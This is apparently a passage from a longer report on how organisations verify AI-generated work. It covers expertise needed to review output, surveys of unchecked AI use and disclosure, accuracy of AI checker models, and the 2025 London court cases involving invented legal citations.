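*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 78 employees at IG, a British online trading company, planned and wrote articles for the company's website. Web analysts normally did this work, but marketing and technology specialists also tried it. With AI, both groups of specialists could plan an article about as well as the web analysts. The marketing specialists could also write one about as well, but the technology specialists could not.

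According to the researchers, the technology specialists were too far from the field to judge and improve the AI's output. Marketers did not know the analysts' job either, but they knew what makes readers interested in a financial product. This suggests that a reviewer needs experience close enough to the job to know what good work looks like, but doesn't need to have done that exact job. However, this was one small experiment at one company, and it measured the quality of the articles, not how many errors each group spotted.

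In *Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI* (2024), Kellogg and colleagues doubt that younger staff will teach everyone else in a company how to check AI's work, even though they often adopt new software first. In the summer of 2023, the researchers interviewed 78 junior BCG consultants who had recently used GPT-4 in an experiment, and asked how they would deal with managers' worries about its risks.

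The juniors' suggestions were often based on a poor understanding of what the model could do. The juniors mostly proposed changing people's habits within a project, for example by agreeing with a manager when to use AI. Experts at the time recommended changing the system itself and how the whole company used it. A team that agrees to check everything carefully still doesn't know where the model tends to fail.

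The criticism is a little harsh, because hardly anyone had much experience of GPT-4 in 2023, and senior consultants might have given no better answers. Juniors can also still teach seniors how to use the tool. But checking depends most on knowing whether a conclusion makes sense for the client, and the senior is often the one who knows. As with the investment bankers' hidden growth rate, the junior should tell the senior what the finished report doesn't show, including which parts AI wrote and which of those nobody has checked.

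### What surveys say about unchecked work

Surveys suggest that staff often use AI output without checking it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said it had led them to make mistakes in their work. The 66% figure includes people who did this with trivial tasks, so it is a poor estimate of how much important work goes unchecked.

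Colleagues find some AI mistakes. *The New Phase of AI Adoption is All About Behaviors* (Holtz and Hobson, 2026), a podcast for communications staff, discusses a survey of 2,000 working adults that Arden University commissioned. In it, 46% said they fixed colleagues' AI mistakes, which took them about seven hours a week on average. People are not very good at estimating such hours, and the survey covers only mistakes that somebody noticed.

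The same survey found that 53% of workers don't tell their supervisors how they use AI, and they may have good reason. In an experiment from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, also described by Holtz and Hobson, 68% of supervisors believed an employee's account of how long a task had taken when the employee had worked alone, but only 24% did when the employee had used AI. When the organisation encouraged AI use, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. When it had no policy, supervisors penalised AI use as they did under a ban.

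A manager who doesn't know that a language model wrote the first draft of a report will probably look for the kinds of mistakes people make. The manager may not look up the references, because that check might seem excessive for a colleague's own careful work. An employer that wants its staff to say which passages AI wrote should tell them explicitly that they may use it, and make sure that those who admit using it are not penalised for it.

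### Can one AI check another?

Walsh's article recommends "judge agents", AI systems whose only job is to criticise other systems' outputs and raise counterarguments. They can read a long report in seconds and don't get tired. If they are accurate, they would leave employees with less to check.

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, tested a similar skill. They asked ChatGPT whether 719 hypotheses from business research were true, and compared its answers with the published findings. It was right 76.5% of the time in 2024, using GPT-3.5, and 80% in 2025, using GPT-5 mini. Since guessing would be right half the time on a true-or-false question, they adjusted the second figure for chance:

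(80% − 50%) / (100% − 50%) = 60%

Even after this adjustment, the score may overstate ChatGPT's ability. If most of the hypotheses were true, ChatGPT could have scored well just by favouring "true", and AutoServe's 76% has the same problem. A company choosing an AI checker should ask what share of false statements it catches and how many correct ones it wrongly flags.

The result is also weak evidence of what the best current models can do. GPT-5 mini was a small, cheap model even in 2025, and it had to judge whether each hypothesis was true without access to the study that tested it. Checking a sentence against a document supplied to the model is usually easier.

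Even a mediocre checker can save time if people use it to decide where to look. Take 100 reports of 50 statements each, with one wrong statement in every report. Suppose the checker flags 80% of the wrong statements and 20% of the correct ones:

| | Wrong statements | Correct statements | Total to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 980 | 1,060 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 3,920 | 3,940 |

Staff who examined only the flagged statements would do about a fifth of the work and could find up to 80 of the 100 errors. But they would get 12 false alarms for every real error, and might start dismissing the flags, as the breast radiologists dismissed most of their tool's marks. They would also miss the other 20 errors, so somebody should still check a sample of the statements that the checker passed.

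A model that checks another model's text would do worse if it shared that model's misconceptions. Two models trained on the same mistaken web page, for example, may both accept its claim. Giving the checker the original documents helps because it can compare the text with them instead of relying only on its training. It should also quote the exact passage that supports or contradicts each statement, rather than write an essay on the report's merits that staff would also have to check.

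### Who could have caught the invented cases?

The two cases the High Court in London considered in June 2025 show how simple some of these checks are. In one, a claim against the London borough of Haringey, a barrister cited five judgments that did not exist. The barrister denied using AI to write the document, and the court did not settle how the citations got there. In the other, a claim worth about £89 million, a solicitor relied on legal research that the client had done with AI tools and other online sources. Of the 45 cases cited, 18 did not exist.

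The barrister, either firm of solicitors, a trainee or a paralegal could have caught the invented cases before they reached a judge, because checking whether a case exists takes a couple of minutes with a database and no legal judgement. Haringey's lawyers searched for the five cases, couldn't find them and asked for copies. The claimant's solicitors could have run the same search, but they dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors".

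The solicitor in the £89 million claim treated the research as reliable, although the client was the person least able to judge it. Looking up all 45 cases would have taken an hour and a half, at two minutes each.

That search would not catch a real judgment cited in support of the wrong argument. Skills4Good AI gives the example, apparently invented, of a litigator who asks an AI tool whether a clause in a commercial contract is enforceable. One of the cases in the answer doesn't match her memory, and when she questions it, the tool gives a longer answer with three more authorities. A paralegal would have found the case in the database and marked it as checked. The litigator reads the judgment and discovers that the court had limited its ruling to consumer contracts.
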